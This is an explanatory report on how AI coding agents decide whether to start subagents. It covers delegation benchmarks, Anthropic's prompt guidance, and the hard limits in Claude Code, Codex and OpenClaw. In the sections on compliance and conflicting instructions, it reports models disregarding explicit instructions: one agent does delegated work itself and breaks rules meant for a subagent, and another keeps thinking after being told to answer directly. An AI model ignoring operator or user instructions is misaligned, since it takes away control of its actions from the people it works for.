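| Opus 5.5, high effort, in Claude Code | $7.31 | $55.83 | $10.32 | $101.63 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max effort, in Codex | $9.70 | $42.78 | $2.09 | $69.86 |

Opus 5.5's decision to delegate could recover its extra cost, even though at face value GPT-6.1 Sol was right to work alone. Opus 5.5 spent $45.80 more but earned $3.01 more per GPU-hour, so at the simulated prices a four-GPU server would make up the difference in about four hours.

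Zhou and colleagues attribute the contrast to how each agent divided the work. Working alone, GPT-6.1 Sol replaced the whole engine within the first hour. With subagents, it kept the GPUs for itself and gave 18 subagents small changes to the existing design. One subagent advised against a rewrite, and the lead agreed. The lead used about 28% of its tool calls for coordination and completed 8 full-length test runs, compared with 21 when it worked alone. Opus 5.5 started six subagents and gave a GPU to each one working on GPU code or benchmarks, so they could test what they wrote.

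But each figure comes from a single run, and the runs varied a great deal. In the same paper's test of effort levels, Opus 5.5 working alone at medium effort earned $11.07 at a cost of $90.77, so it earned more than the team and spent less. The high-effort run used as the baseline had stopped after 7.2 of its 12 hours. A weak baseline could therefore explain much of the apparent gain from subagents.

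### Needless delegation in office work

*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured over-delegation and under-delegation on 166 tasks from settings such as course administration, company databases and stock research. Annotators judged that 89 tasks needed subagents and 77 did not, based on how much each task would benefit from parallel work and from keeping bulky search results out of the lead agent's context window. The under-delegation rate is the share of the 89 tasks on which a model started no subagents, and the over-delegation rate is the share of the 77 on which it started at least one.

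The researchers ran eight models in one harness, with guidance and examples on delegation in the prompt. They also ran each model alone. The last two columns are calculated from their normalised scores and cover only tasks that the model chose to delegate. The cost comparison uses successful runs.

| Model | Missed (of 89) | Needless (of 77) | Total errors | Success compared with working alone | Cost compared with working alone |
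|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35 | 23 | 58 | −15% | 1.9 times |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 50 | 58 | +3% | 1.5 times |
| Kimi K3 | 45 | 13 | 58 | +29% | 0.96 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15 | 44 | 59 | +2% | 2.0 times |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 14 | 46 | 60 | +19% | 1.6 times |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 24 | 39 | 63 | +5% | 2.1 times |
| MiniMax M3 | 71 | 7 | 78 | −25% | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 72 | 79 | −26% | 2.7 times |

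GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on 93.5% of the tasks that supposedly needed no subagents, and MiniMax M3 failed to delegate on 79.7% of those that did. Always delegating would have produced 77 errors, slightly fewer than either model made. The other six models made 58 to 63 errors each, but the split between unnecessary and missed delegation differed greatly among them.

The labels are the weak point, because they record what annotators expected to help. Ding and colleagues also gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the annotators' plan for each task. It followed the plans almost perfectly but succeeded only about as often as it did working alone. It took about 13% fewer critical steps (Moonshot's measure of parallel running time) and cost about 3.2 times as much. An operator who doesn't value speed highly could reasonably conclude that models were right not to delegate in many of the cases labeled "missed".

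The choice to delegate also depended on which subagents the harness offered. With three general types available, DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 47 delegations and made 7 needless ones. With specialised types, such as a financial analyst and a report builder, it missed 15 and made 44 needless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on 154 of the 166 tasks here but had started no subagents when reviewing files in Codex.

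Across all eight models, 130 failures became successes when subagents were available, and 124 successes became failures. The researchers classed 625 of their paired comparisons as beneficial, but the model never delegated in 305 of those, so ordinary variation between runs, or the different prompt, must explain a large part of the differences. When delegation made a model fail a task it could solve alone, the most common cause was an error that a subagent passed on and the lead agent did not catch.

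*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of delegating on questions from before and after the lead model's training cutoff. Delegation did not consistently improve accuracy, and a lead that lacked the necessary knowledge could do much worse by delegating than by using tools directly. A lead that knows little about a subject probably writes poorer briefs and has more trouble noticing a wrong answer.

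Some models may also delegate out of habit. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) reports that Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its runs on accounting tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 did so in 12–13%. Yet Fable 5 scored 0.8 points lower in the harness with subagents than in a simpler one. The paper attributes heavy delegation to the models' preferences, not to better performance. But the comparison changed the whole harness, so it doesn't isolate the effect of subagents.

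### SwarmBench and the quality of delegation

A model can be right to delegate and still do it badly. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, published in August, tested ten models as lead agents on eight tasks with 50 examples each. They grouped the tasks by the skill that each one mainly tests:

- **Dividing the work:** hard mathematics problems, downloading the right files from sites full of near-duplicates, and answering questions about more than 24 documents.
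- **Delegating it:** reviewing a research paper from several perspectives, tracing the cause of a software failure, and a treasure hunt in which the lead sends scouts and carriers across an unknown map.
- **Combining the results:** writing long survey articles, and filling in large tables from web searches.

For each subagent, the lead writes a role and a brief, chooses the tools, and picks one of six cheaper models based on a short description of each. The lead isn't allowed to use tools or answer the question, and it can't see part of the task. It therefore always has to delegate, so the scores don't measure how well a model decides when to work alone.

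The table averages the task scores within each group. All scores are out of 100.

| Lead model | Dividing | Delegating | Combining | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.2 | 32.5 | 43.4 | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.1 | 29.8 | 45.2 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53.5 | 27.8 | 40.5 | 40.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55.8 | 27.5 | 36.5 | 40.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 57.1 | 27.4 | 34.4 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.6 | 29.4 | 30.1 | 38.6 |
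| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 49.0 | 24.5 | 31.0 | 35.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.6 | 28.7 | 29.8 | 33.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 38.7 | 31.2 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 37.4 | 16.9 | 19.1 | 25.2 |

Scores in the middle group differed sharply by task. Most leads scored above 75 on the paper reviews, but none scored above 10.4 on the failure analysis or the treasure hunt.

Gao and colleagues also gave a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent the same average budget as a team led by that model, on four of the tasks. On long articles, the agent scored 26.2 with its usual budget and 31.3 with the larger one, while the team scored 40.5, so the extra spending accounts for about a third of the team's advantage there. The team also beat the agent with the larger budget on multi-document questions and web searches, but not on failure analysis. Because the team could also use five other models, the test doesn't isolate the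 effect of delegation.

Running more subagents at once did not reliably save more time. Kimi K2.5, whose developer trained it to work in parallel, ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. When the researchers gave leads notes from earlier runs, scores rose in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. The most useful notes described how each helper model had performed.

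### Asking a model whether the helpers were justified

Gao and colleagues had a language model read the record of each run and score how the lead divided the work, created and briefed subagents, and combined their results, each from 0 to 100. For the second score, good behaviour means specific roles that don't overlap, a suitable model for each job, bounded tasks, and a number of helpers that the task's structure justifies. The prompt also lists common failures:

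- vague roles, such as "help me think"
- a choice of model that ignores the descriptions
- a task too broad for one helper
- helpers with overlapping responsibilities
- starting a helper and then giving it no clear task

These are instructions for the judge. The researchers do not count how often each failure occurred, but they report that leads scored lowest on combining results.

A judge can identify a vague role from the record of one run, but not whether five helpers were better than two, because the record doesn't show what two would have achieved. The judge is also prompted to penalise missing delegation. This makes sense when the lead agent can't do the work itself, but it would bias a test in which the lead agent could.

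In GPT-6.1 Sol's engineering run, the 18 subagents had narrow, specific assignments, which this rubric would probably reward, but the result earned about a fifth of what the model earned alone. *DecisionBench* (2026), a benchmark with 23,375 task runs across 11 models, also reports that its measure of how faithfully agents delegate did not correlate with the quality of their results.

To check the judge, a human annotator scored 50 runs from each task. The annotator's delegation scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the judge's, so the judge shares much of one person's impression. But neither could tell from a run whether a different number of subagents would have worked better. Testing that would require rerunning the task with fewer subagents and with more.

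### A 2,000-file codebase

One programmer's report suggests that Opus delegates too little. *Forcing Opus to use subagents instead of reading files itself*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes forbidding Opus to read files while it diagnosed problems and planned changes in a 2,000-file codebase. Opus had to send subagents running cheaper models to explore the code, then work from their short reports. The programmer says this cut token use about fourfold and noticed no loss of quality.

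When Opus could read files freely, it would open a 1,000-line specification and then follow its references to other files. One session used 7.5 million tokens before any work began. The author attributes this to the model rereading the material on every later turn, the same effect shown in the earlier token calculation.

This is a single, uncontrolled report, and the person who designed the rule also judged the quality. Mapping 20 files reportedly took about 10,000 tokens, or 500 per file, so the subagents probably searched or skimmed the files and could have missed a fault in the parts they didn't read.

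The author concludes that a model should delegate when in doubt, while Anthropic warns that Opus 4.6 may start a subagent where a direct search would do. Both can be right, because exploring 2,000 files is a much larger job than a single search.

### Where the errors fall, and whether stronger models make fewer

Agents most clearly delegate too little on large reading jobs, where they left files unopened and missed faults that subagents would have helped them find. They often delegate too much on office tasks that one agent can finish, at least when the prompt encourages delegation. On those tasks, over-delegation wastes money more often than it ruins the answer.

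Stronger models seem to delegate more competently. In SwarmBench, the large Qwen model scored 15 points higher than the small one. *The Harness Effect* (2026), a study of business agents, rates the reliability of delegation at about 0.85 for its two strongest models and 0.42 to 0.45 for its fastest, cheapest ones. Neither result shows that a stronger model is better at deciding whether to delegate.

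Stronger models were not clearly better at that decision on the office tasks. GLM-5.3 made 58 errors and its smaller Flash version made 63, while GPT-5.6 Sol made more than either. Kimi K3, the largest model whose size is public, made as many errors as GLM-5.3. But it was the only model whose chosen delegations both raised success and lowered cost, and it delegated on just 57 of the 166 tasks. MiniMax M3 delegated on even fewer, 25, and did worse on those than when it worked alone.

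## How far do written instructions restrain delegation?

Models delegate too much on some tasks and too little on others, and the easiest correction is to add a sentence to the prompt saying when to delegate. The harness passes that sentence to the model as text and doesn't check whether the model obeys it. Anthropic says its own instructions for Opus 5 can only steer the model, and it tells operators to set enforced limits as well.

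### Where the text goes

Suppose a team wants its security reviewer to run after every change to the login code, and no other subagents to start. In Claude Code, it can write this in several places:

- **The reviewer's description.** The model reads it when choosing a subagent, and Anthropic suggests adding "use proactively" to encourage delegation without a request.
- **The system prompt.** A developer who builds an application on the Claude Code loop can put a general rule here.
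- **The project files.** A rule here applies to everyone who works on the codebase.
- **The user's request.** Naming the reviewer usually leads the model to start it, for that task.

The model has to weigh all of these instructions against each other, and their wording also affects the result. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which respond strongly to the system prompt, Anthropic recommends replacing phrases such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when" with a plain "Use this tool when". It also advises giving the reason for a rule, since the model can generalise from it. The reason can change whether delegation is the right choice. Splitting a very large search among subagents may still make sense if the operator wants to save money, since it may be cheaper, but probably not if the operator wants a record that one person can follow.

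### Anthropic's two sample instructions

Anthropic's general sample instruction allows subagents for tasks that can run in parallel, need their own context window, or belong to independent lines of work. Under it, the model should do simple tasks, sequential steps, edits to a single file, and anything that depends on keeping context between steps itself.

Anthropic's sample instructions for Opus 5 are stricter and limit subagents to large, independent tasks that can run in parallel. Under them, the model should not delegate work it can finish in "a handful of tool calls" or use a subagent to check its own work, and it should prefer one subagent to several.

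The table applies a literal reading of each sample to five jobs.

| Job | General sample | Opus 5 sample |
|---|---|---|
| Find where the code calls the login function | Direct work | Direct work |
| Summarise three short, unrelated files | Subagents allowed | Direct work |
| Audit three large, independent services | Subagents allowed | Subagents allowed |
| Get a fresh opinion on code the lead has just written | Subagent allowed | Direct work |
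| Run a test suite that prints thousands of lines | Subagent allowed | Direct work |

The last row shows a case that the stricter wording misses. Under that wording, the model should run the tests itself because they take only one or two tool calls, but the output then fills the lead's context window. Anthropic's guide to subagents describes isolating such output as one of their most effective uses. An operator who adopts the Opus 5 sample may want to add an exception for this use.

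Both samples also require the model to judge a job's size in advance, and "a handful" has no exact value.

### The Opus 5 instruction in Claude Code

Claude Code's instructions on subagents became more restrictive shortly before Opus 5 arrived. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026), an outside account of changes to the program, dates the change to 19 July. According to these notes, Anthropic told Claude not to start subagents unless the user asked for one or named a type, and not to treat a word like "thorough" as a request. The stated reason was that each subagent starts without context and has to work it out again. Anthropic also told Claude not to repeat a subagent's searches after delegating a task.

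Claude Code version 2.1.219 made Opus 5 the default Opus model (Anthropic, 2026). On 24 July, a user filed a bug report claiming that this version instructed Opus 5 not to call the Agent tool unless the user requested it. In *Claude Code Opus 5 Not Using Subagents*, Mercer (2026) describes the report, which was still open on 31 July, as a user's diagnosis that Anthropic had not confirmed. Enterprise DNA's *A Reddit user found a hardcoded instruction* credits the discovery to a Reddit user and says it received 24 points on the discussion site Hacker News. That is a small response, and neither account establishes how many users were affected.

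Anthropic's documentation now confirms the main claim. When an application uses Opus 5 with the built-in system prompt (the claude_code preset), Claude Code adds a line telling the model not to call the Agent tool unless asked, though the tool stays available. The documentation doesn't mention the bug report, but the same passage says that Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, which is probably why Claude Code adds the line.

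The built-in line is much stricter than the sample Anthropic gives everyone else. Under it, the model does every job in the table itself, including the audit of three large services, unless the user asks it to delegate. Applications without the built-in prompt don't get the line, so the same model may almost never delegate in one application and delegate freely in another.

The file reviews by Smyth and colleagues give an idea of how the built-in line can hurt results. Opus 5 delegated only when the prompt required it, and it completed far more reviews when it did, though the wording of the prompts explained part of the gap. A user with a large review who doesn't know that the model delegates only on request could miss faults that subagents would have found.

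Mercer advises users whose agents delegate too little to request delegation explicitly. A project rule such as "delegate when useful" leaves it unclear whether the user has requested a subagent, so he suggests writing "I am requesting the Agent tool for these cases", followed by a list of those cases and a limit of two subagents. He also describes a hook that adds a similar request to every user message. The hook uses tokens on every turn, and Mercer calls it a community workaround. When a review must happen, he recommends selecting the subagent with an @ sign.

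Operators who tuned their prompts in July could not rely on the surrounding text staying the same. Tech Dev Notes' release list, *Claude Code*, mentions changes to subagent guidance or behaviour in at least nine releases between 4 August and 10 September. Its entries are brief third-party summaries that don't show how much any one change mattered, but they are a good reason to record the program's version along with the model's name when testing an instruction.

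### Instructions written for an older model

An instruction can become harmful when the model changes. For example, Opus 5 already checks its own work, so Anthropic advises deleting old instructions such as "use a subagent to verify" rather than rewording them. It also advises removing any separate checking steps that developers have built into the harness.

Restrictive instructions can also restrict too much. Anthropic warns that if a code review prompt asks Opus 5 to be conservative, the model may take this literally and report fewer faults. It recommends asking for every fault and filtering the results afterwards. An instruction to "avoid subagents" could similarly make the model delegate too little on a large audit. Filtering wouldn't help in that case, because it can't make up for work the model never delegated.

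### Rules that stop at the first layer

Ordinary subagents never see the lead's system prompt, which matters more when they can delegate too. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.219 Major Updates* (2026), the release that introduced Opus 5 also raised the default number of subagent layers from one to three, which let subagents start their own subagents. According to the bug report, Anthropic told the lead to delegate less in that same release.

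Suppose a user asks for three security reviewers, and the system prompt forbids any subagent that the user hasn't requested. The lead agent obeys and starts three. The reviewers haven't received that rule, and each one finds four possible faults and starts a subagent to check each fault. Anthropic gives this pattern as an example of useful nesting. The session now has 15 subagents, 12 of which the user didn't request. If each of the 12 checkers makes four tool calls, together they read 624,000 tokens under the assumptions of the earlier worked example.

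The table shows which agents receive a rule, depending on where someone writes it. A fork copies the lead's prompt and conversation, so it receives most of what the lead has.

| Where the rule is | Lead | Ordinary subagents | Forks of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead's system prompt | Yes | No | Yes |
| User's request | Yes | Only if the lead repeats it in the brief | Yes |
| Project files | Yes | Most, but not the built-in Explore and Plan | Yes |
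| One subagent's own prompt | No | That type only | No |
| Text appended to subagent prompts | No | Yes, at every depth | No |

The option in the last row, --append-subagent-system-prompt, adds the operator's text to the end of every subagent's system prompt, including those of subagents that other subagents start. Operators can put a longer text in a file. The option works only in non-interactive mode, which suits scheduled or automated jobs, so a person working in an ordinary terminal session has to use the project files or the subagent definitions instead. Because all subagents get the same text, a ban on further delegation also applies to a reviewer that was supposed to start checkers.

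Guidance on delegation could also reach every layer that has the Agent tool through that tool's description, because a subagent that can use a tool also receives its definition. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company moved instructions about tools from Claude Code's system prompt into the tools' descriptions to avoid repetition. The Opus 5 line, however, is in the system prompt.

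### Instructions that conflict

The harness in Cursor, a code editor, gives each subagent a reminder not to start others unless the user or the parent agent requests it. *System Prompt breaking reliable Subagent Spawning*, a bug report from a user of a March 2026 version, describes this rule interfering with delegation the user wanted. The user had set up a reviewer only to start four specialised reviewers and merge their findings. That should have counted as a request, but the reviewer often did the work alone.

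The user posted the model's reasoning from one such run. The model first concluded that it should have started the four reviewers, then reasoned that they would mostly repeat its work because it had already read all the files. After rereading its brief, it concluded again that it should start them, but it finally decided against this because of the delay and because the user might prefer a direct answer. The reasoning also mentions an order to ignore such reminders. The user had presumably written that order, but the model attributed it to the reminder.

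Cursor acknowledged that the reminder can confuse the model. It suggested having the top agent start the four reviewers directly, or stating in the brief that the subagent must start others, but warned that results could vary. The user reported that emphatically stating that delegation was allowed made it "a bit more consistent". The trace covers only one run, with the model chosen automatically, so it shows what can happen when instructions conflict but not how often it happens.

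In their own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's staff found single requests that contained contradictory instructions from the system prompt, skills and user about matters such as code comments. Anthropic says Claude usually works out what the user wants but has to think harder to do so. A conflict can therefore use extra tokens even when Claude resolves it correctly.

The Opus 5 line creates a conflict of this kind. A team that followed Anthropic's advice may have written "use proactively" in a reviewer's description. When the built-in prompt is in use, the model also receives an instruction not to use the Agent tool unless asked. It is unclear whether the description counts as asking, so the model could interpret it differently from one run to the next.

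### Willison's standing memory

Instructions can also encourage delegation, and the model may save them for later sessions. Willison (2026) wanted to use less of his allowance for Fable, an expensive model, so on 3 July 2026 he told Claude Code to use its judgement to pick a suitable less powerful model for every coding task and run it in a subagent. Claude saved this instruction in a memory file for the project, to apply in later sessions.

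The file quotes Willison's sentence and the date, then adds much that he had not written. It gives cost as the reason. It assigns substantial coding to Sonnet and trivial edits to Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model line, and requires the lead to review the result before committing it. The lead keeps design, auditing and other work that depends on judgement. Willison reported that the arrangement seemed to be working well and that his allowance was shrinking more slowly, but he didn't compare it with having the lead do the same tasks itself.

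This instruction would start subagents on jobs that Anthropic's Opus 5 sample would keep with the lead, such as a small edit. Its purpose is different, since it aims for a cheaper model rather than parallel work. In the earlier worked example, a job of four tool calls cost the equivalent of 19,600 full-price tokens when done directly, and delegation added 12,000 for the lead. If the cheaper model charges a fraction p of the lead's price, delegation saves money when

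12,000 + 19,600p < 19,600

which means that p must be below about 0.39. The calculation leaves out the lead's review, which raises the cost of delegating, and the tokens written, which favour the cheaper model when the job is mostly writing code.

The lead's saved memory doesn't load into ordinary subagents, so this file would not cause the coding subagents to delegate further. The file stays in place when the user changes the lead's model or when prices change. A user who wonders why Claude Code delegates small edits would have to check the project's memory folder as well as the prompt.

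### Evidence on compliance

The available evidence on how far written instructions restrain delegation is indirect. Anthropic's guides give no figure for how often a model follows either sample instruction or the built-in line, and no published study seems to have varied only such an instruction and counted the subagents.

Smyth and colleagues came closest to measuring this. They ran Opus 5 100 times with the choice to delegate left open, apparently with the built-in instruction in place, and it started no subagents. If the runs were independent, the true share of runs with subagents could still be as high as about 3%. The uncertainty is larger than that because the runs covered only five tasks. The experiment also included no runs without the instruction. Still, Anthropic describes Opus 5 as quick to delegate and the tasks were large, so the instruction is the most plausible explanation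 for the absence of subagents.

Compliance depends on the model and the behaviour. In Ding and colleagues' office tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash followed written delegation plans almost perfectly. Anthropic says that an instruction to make independent tool calls in parallel can raise the rate of parallel calls to about 100%, though it doesn't describe the test. But Anthropic also found that telling Fable 5.2 to answer directly did not stop it from thinking at medium effort or above, and recommends lowering the effort level instead. That instruction was about thinking rather than subagents, but it shows that a recent model can fail to follow a plain request to do less.

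*Agent ignores explicit /subagent invocation and fulfills request directly* describes a delegation failure in Cursor. A user typed a command to hand work to a particular subagent, and the harness inserted an instruction to delegate. But the lead agent did the work itself and broke rules that only the subagent's prompt contained. The reply on Cursor's forum described the inserted text as a "prompt-level hint" without hard enforcement. The user was running Composer-2-fast, so the case is weak evidence about other models.

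It is easy to measure how well a model follows a flat ban, because any subagent that nobody requested breaks it. Anthropic's sample wording is harder to test because someone must first decide which tasks are large and independent. A tester would then have to report both how often the model delegates small tasks despite the instruction and how often it still delegates the large ones. An instruction that stopped all delegation would reduce the first rate to zero, as intended, but would also reduce the second to zero.

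Anthropic's "claude plugin eval" command can test a subagent distributed as a plugin (an installable extension). It runs a set of prompts with and without the plugin and scores the results, so a developer can measure how reliably Claude delegates to the subagent. A similar comparison, with and without a written restriction, would show how well the restriction works.

A model that usually obeys a written ban on subagents will still break it often in a busy system. If it broke the ban in 1% of sessions, a firm running 10,000 sessions a day would have about 100 violations a day. The ban would not limit how many subagents those sessions started or how much they spent.

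## What hard limits can operators set, and what does each one bound?

A hard limit is a rule about delegation that the harness enforces whatever the model decides. If the operator allows five subagents at a time, the harness refuses to start a sixth while five are running. Most limits restrict one quantity, such as how many subagents run at once, and don't cap the total number or total cost, so an operator who wants to limit spending needs to know which quantity each setting restricts.

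### Defaults in Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw

The table compares Claude Code and Codex with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. The figures come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's subagent guides and from OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. "None listed" means the guide doesn't describe such a setting, though the product may have one.

| Limit | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw |
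|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of subagents below the lead | 3 | None listed | 5 |
| Subagents at once | 20 per session | Codex picks a number unless the operator sets one | 8 overall |
| Active subagents per parent | No separate limit | None listed | 5 |
| Total subagents in a session | No limit | None listed | None listed |
| Length of one subagent's run | Optional turn limit | None listed | Optional time limit |
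| Spend | Optional cap, off by default | None listed | None listed |
| One model for all subagents | Optional, and the lead can't override it | Optional default, which the lead can override | None listed |

The Codex figures are the least certain. A sample configuration in OpenAI's earlier guide used six threads (a thread is one subagent's run) and a depth of one. *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the same numbers. OpenAI's current guide has no depth setting, and its sample configurations use six or eight threads.

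A post on the Chinese programming site CSDN reproduces text that Codex gives the model along with its spawning tool. According to this text, a spawned agent can start subagents of its own. If the text is current, Codex no longer limits subagents to one layer, but a second-hand copy is weak evidence. An operator who depends on a depth limit in Codex should test it by asking a subagent to start another.

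OpenAI's Agents API allows six subagents at once by default, not counting the lead. Vaughan reports that the Responses API, another interface for calling OpenAI's models, has a default limit of three across the whole tree of subagents. Both interfaces name the setting max_concurrent_subagents, so a programmer who relies on the default could halve the limit by moving from the Agents API to the Responses API.

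### Removing the tool or restricting the types

The strictest limit is to take away the tool that starts subagents. In Claude Code, the operator can leave the Agent tool out of an agent's tool list or add it to the list of banned tools. Anthropic says a subagent without a tool works without it and gets no error or permission prompt. In Codex, setting agents.enabled to false turns off the multi-agent tools.

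OpenClaw's depth setting can't stop the main agent from starting subagents. Its lowest value is 1, and according to OpenClaw the main agent can always start them. The operator would have to restrict the main agent's tools instead.

After an operator removes the Agent tool in Claude Code, the lead agent may still have the Workflow tool, which starts dynamic workflows that can run hundreds of agents. An operator who wants no subagents has to block both tools. The Workflow tool needs blocking only for the lead, because ordinary subagents never receive it.

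A milder option is to allow only certain types of subagent. For Claude Code sessions that a user starts as a custom agent, the operator can put Agent(security-reviewer) in that agent's tool list. The model's list of available subagents then includes only the security reviewer, and a request for any other type fails. The operator can also ban only particular types. For example, a rule against Agent(fork) stops the model from starting forks.

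Anthropic notes that the list of allowed types works only for the agent that runs the session. If the security reviewer's definition includes the Agent tool, Claude Code ignores any list of types there, so the reviewer can start other kinds of subagent. The operator can prevent this by removing the Agent tool from the reviewer's definition.

A programmer can also remove the built-in subagents from an application. Otherwise, a call that doesn't name a subagent type starts a general-purpose subagent, even if the programmer defined no subagents. After the removal, that call fails with the message "subagent_type is required".

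Restricting subagent types controls what subagents can do, but not how many a lead agent can start. For example, a lead that may start only security reviewers can still start 300 of them.

### Spawn depth and the size of the tree

Spawn depth is the number of layers of subagents below the lead agent. With a limit of 1, the lead can start subagents, but they can't start their own. With a limit of 2, a subagent such as a security reviewer can start checkers, but the checkers can't start subagents.

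Claude Code enforces the depth limit by withholding the Agent tool from subagents in the bottom layer. Each of these subagents does the delegated work itself and returns one summary. OpenClaw also withholds its spawning tools at the limit. It applies the current setting to existing sessions, so when an operator lowers the limit, agents that are now too deep lose those tools.

A fork at Claude Code's depth limit keeps the Agent tool, but any call to it returns an error. The tool is probably kept to reduce cost, because removing it would change the text that the fork shares with its parent, and the provider could then no longer reuse its stored processing of that text.

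If every agent above the bottom layer starts b subagents and there are d layers, the total number of subagents is

b + b² + … + b^d = b(b^d − 1) / (b − 1)

The table gives the total for three values of b.

| Layers | 3 subagents per agent | 5 per agent | 10 per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 30 | 110 |
| 3 | 39 | 155 | 1,110 |
| 4 | 120 | 780 | 11,110 |
| 5 | 363 | 3,905 | 111,110 |

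OpenClaw's defaults of five layers and five active subagents per parent allow up to 3,905 subagents at once. Reducing the depth to three layers lowers that maximum to 155. Most real trees will be much smaller, since few tasks divide into five useful parts at every layer.

However, the total can exceed 3,905, because OpenClaw counts only active subagents towards the limit of five. A parent can start a sixth when one of the first five finishes. Claude Code has no separate limit on how many subagents an agent starts, so even a depth limit of 1 doesn't bound the total. A depth limit does stop the number of subagents from multiplying through further layers, which is the fastest way for a tree to grow.

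### How Claude Code's nesting rules changed

Nesting is when subagents start their own subagents. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code shows that the company first prevented nesting, then allowed up to five levels of it, and then changed the default twice within four days.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 July 2025 | Users can create custom subagents |
| 30 July 2025 | Anthropic fixes "unintended access to the recursive agent tool" |
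| 10 June 2026 | Subagents can start subagents, up to five levels deep |
| 17 July 2026 | A session can start at most 200 subagents by default |
| 21 July 2026 | Nesting is off by default, but operators can set a depth; at most 20 subagents run at once by default |
| 24 July 2026 | The default depth rises to three layers |
| 7 August 2026 | Anthropic removes the limit of 200 per session |

The 2025 fix shows that Anthropic treated nesting as a fault soon after it introduced custom subagents. In the June 2026 release notes for *v2.1.172*, Anthropic presents nesting as a new feature. In a summary of that week's changes, Anthropic (2026) says the five-level cap was meant "to prevent runaway concurrent trees".

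The five-level limit was a weak safeguard against agents starting too many subagents. If each agent started five, there would be 3,905 subagents, and Anthropic did not cap the number running at once until six weeks later. By then, agents had also been handing their entire task to another subagent, which adds the overhead of a new agent without dividing the work. Anthropic reported on 7 July that it had made this less likely.

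Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) lists the 21 July change as breaking, because anyone who relied on several layers of subagents now had to turn nesting on. Three days later, in the release that introduced Opus 5, Anthropic turned nesting back on by default, with a limit of three layers. The changelog gives no reason. Nesting may have seemed safe enough because the new cap of 20 limited how many subagents could run at the same time.

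Of these settings, only the limit of 200 bounded the total number of subagents, though a user could reset the count with /clear. According to Anthropic's note on the limit's removal, long-running sessions no longer refuse new agents. If subagents take three minutes each and 20 run at once, a session would reach 200 subagents in half an hour, so the limit could easily have blocked legitimate work.

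Anthropic tells programmers to upgrade before relying on the limits, because some are missing or have different defaults in earlier releases.

### Concurrency caps and throughput

A concurrency cap limits how many subagents run at the same time. When 20 are running in a Claude Code session, a request for another returns the error "Concurrent subagent limit reached", with an instruction not to retry. The model can do the work itself, carry on with something else or leave it undone. Requests succeed again once fewer than 20 are running.

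The Codex tool text that CSDN reproduces includes the session's limit, so a lead agent can plan how many subagents to start before it reaches the cap. The limit applies to open threads, so a finished subagent may still count toward it until Codex closes its thread, which users can ask it to do.

A concurrency cap can also block nested subagents. Suppose a lead in Claude Code starts 20 security reviewers, and each tries to start a checker for a fault it has found. The reviewers fill all 20 places under the cap, so the harness refuses every checker until a reviewer finishes. The refused reviewers have to check their own findings or report them unchecked. The lead could avoid this by starting fewer reviewers, but the cap doesn't reserve places for lower layers.

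Anthropic lists several exceptions to the cap in Claude Code:

- The cap doesn't apply in sessions that use ultracode, a mode documented with the effort levels.
- A fork that the user starts with the /subtask command takes a place, but the harness never refuses it.
- A finished subagent that resumes work takes a place without a check, so resumptions can push the number above 20.
- Workflow agents and the members of agent teams follow their own limits.

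Even without exceptions, the cap controls only how quickly the total can grow. If C subagents run at once and each takes t minutes, the number that can run in T minutes is

N = C × T / t

If 20 subagents run at once and each takes three minutes, 400 can finish in an hour, or 9,600 in a day. At the same pace, OpenClaw's overall cap of eight would allow 160 an hour. A lead that starts many trivial subagents can run more of them under the same cap because each one finishes sooner.

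The cost of 400 subagents depends on the model. In the earlier worked example, a subagent makes ten tool calls and reads 190,000 tokens, 28,000 of them for the first time. According to Anthropic's changelog, Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. At those prices, input costs about 26 cents per subagent, or about $103 for 400. This leaves out the text the subagents write, the lead agent's own use and any fee for storing text in the cache.

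Raising the cap from 20 to 40 could double that hourly cost. The total cost also depends on how long the session lasts, which a concurrency cap doesn't limit.

### Turn and time limits

In Claude Code, the operator can limit how many turns a subagent takes by setting maxTurns in its definition. At the limit, the harness stops the subagent and returns its output to the lead, marked as partial. The lead can use the partial output, start another subagent or resume the first one.

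maxTurns limits each stretch of a subagent's work, not the whole job, because the lead can resume the subagent. A resumed subagent starts from its full history, so later stretches can also use more tokens. With one tool call per turn and the same token figures as before, a subagent with a limit of 20 turns reads 580,000 tokens. If the lead resumes it for another 20 turns, it reads a further 1.38 million.

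A turn limit still helps when a subagent gets stuck, for example when it keeps rerunning a failing test, because the lead agent gets a chance to notice the problem and change the brief. But the limit can also cut off a subagent that is close to finishing, and the harness can't distinguish the two cases.

OpenClaw limits time instead of turns. Its sample configuration stops a subagent after 900 seconds, and a value of 0 means no timeout. A time limit stops a subagent that waits endlessly for a slow program, even though the wait may use only one turn. Time is less closely tied to cost than turns are, since two subagents can use very different numbers of tokens in 15 minutes.

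Neither limit bounds the number of subagents. A lead that receives partial results may well start more of them to finish the job.

### Forcing a cheaper model

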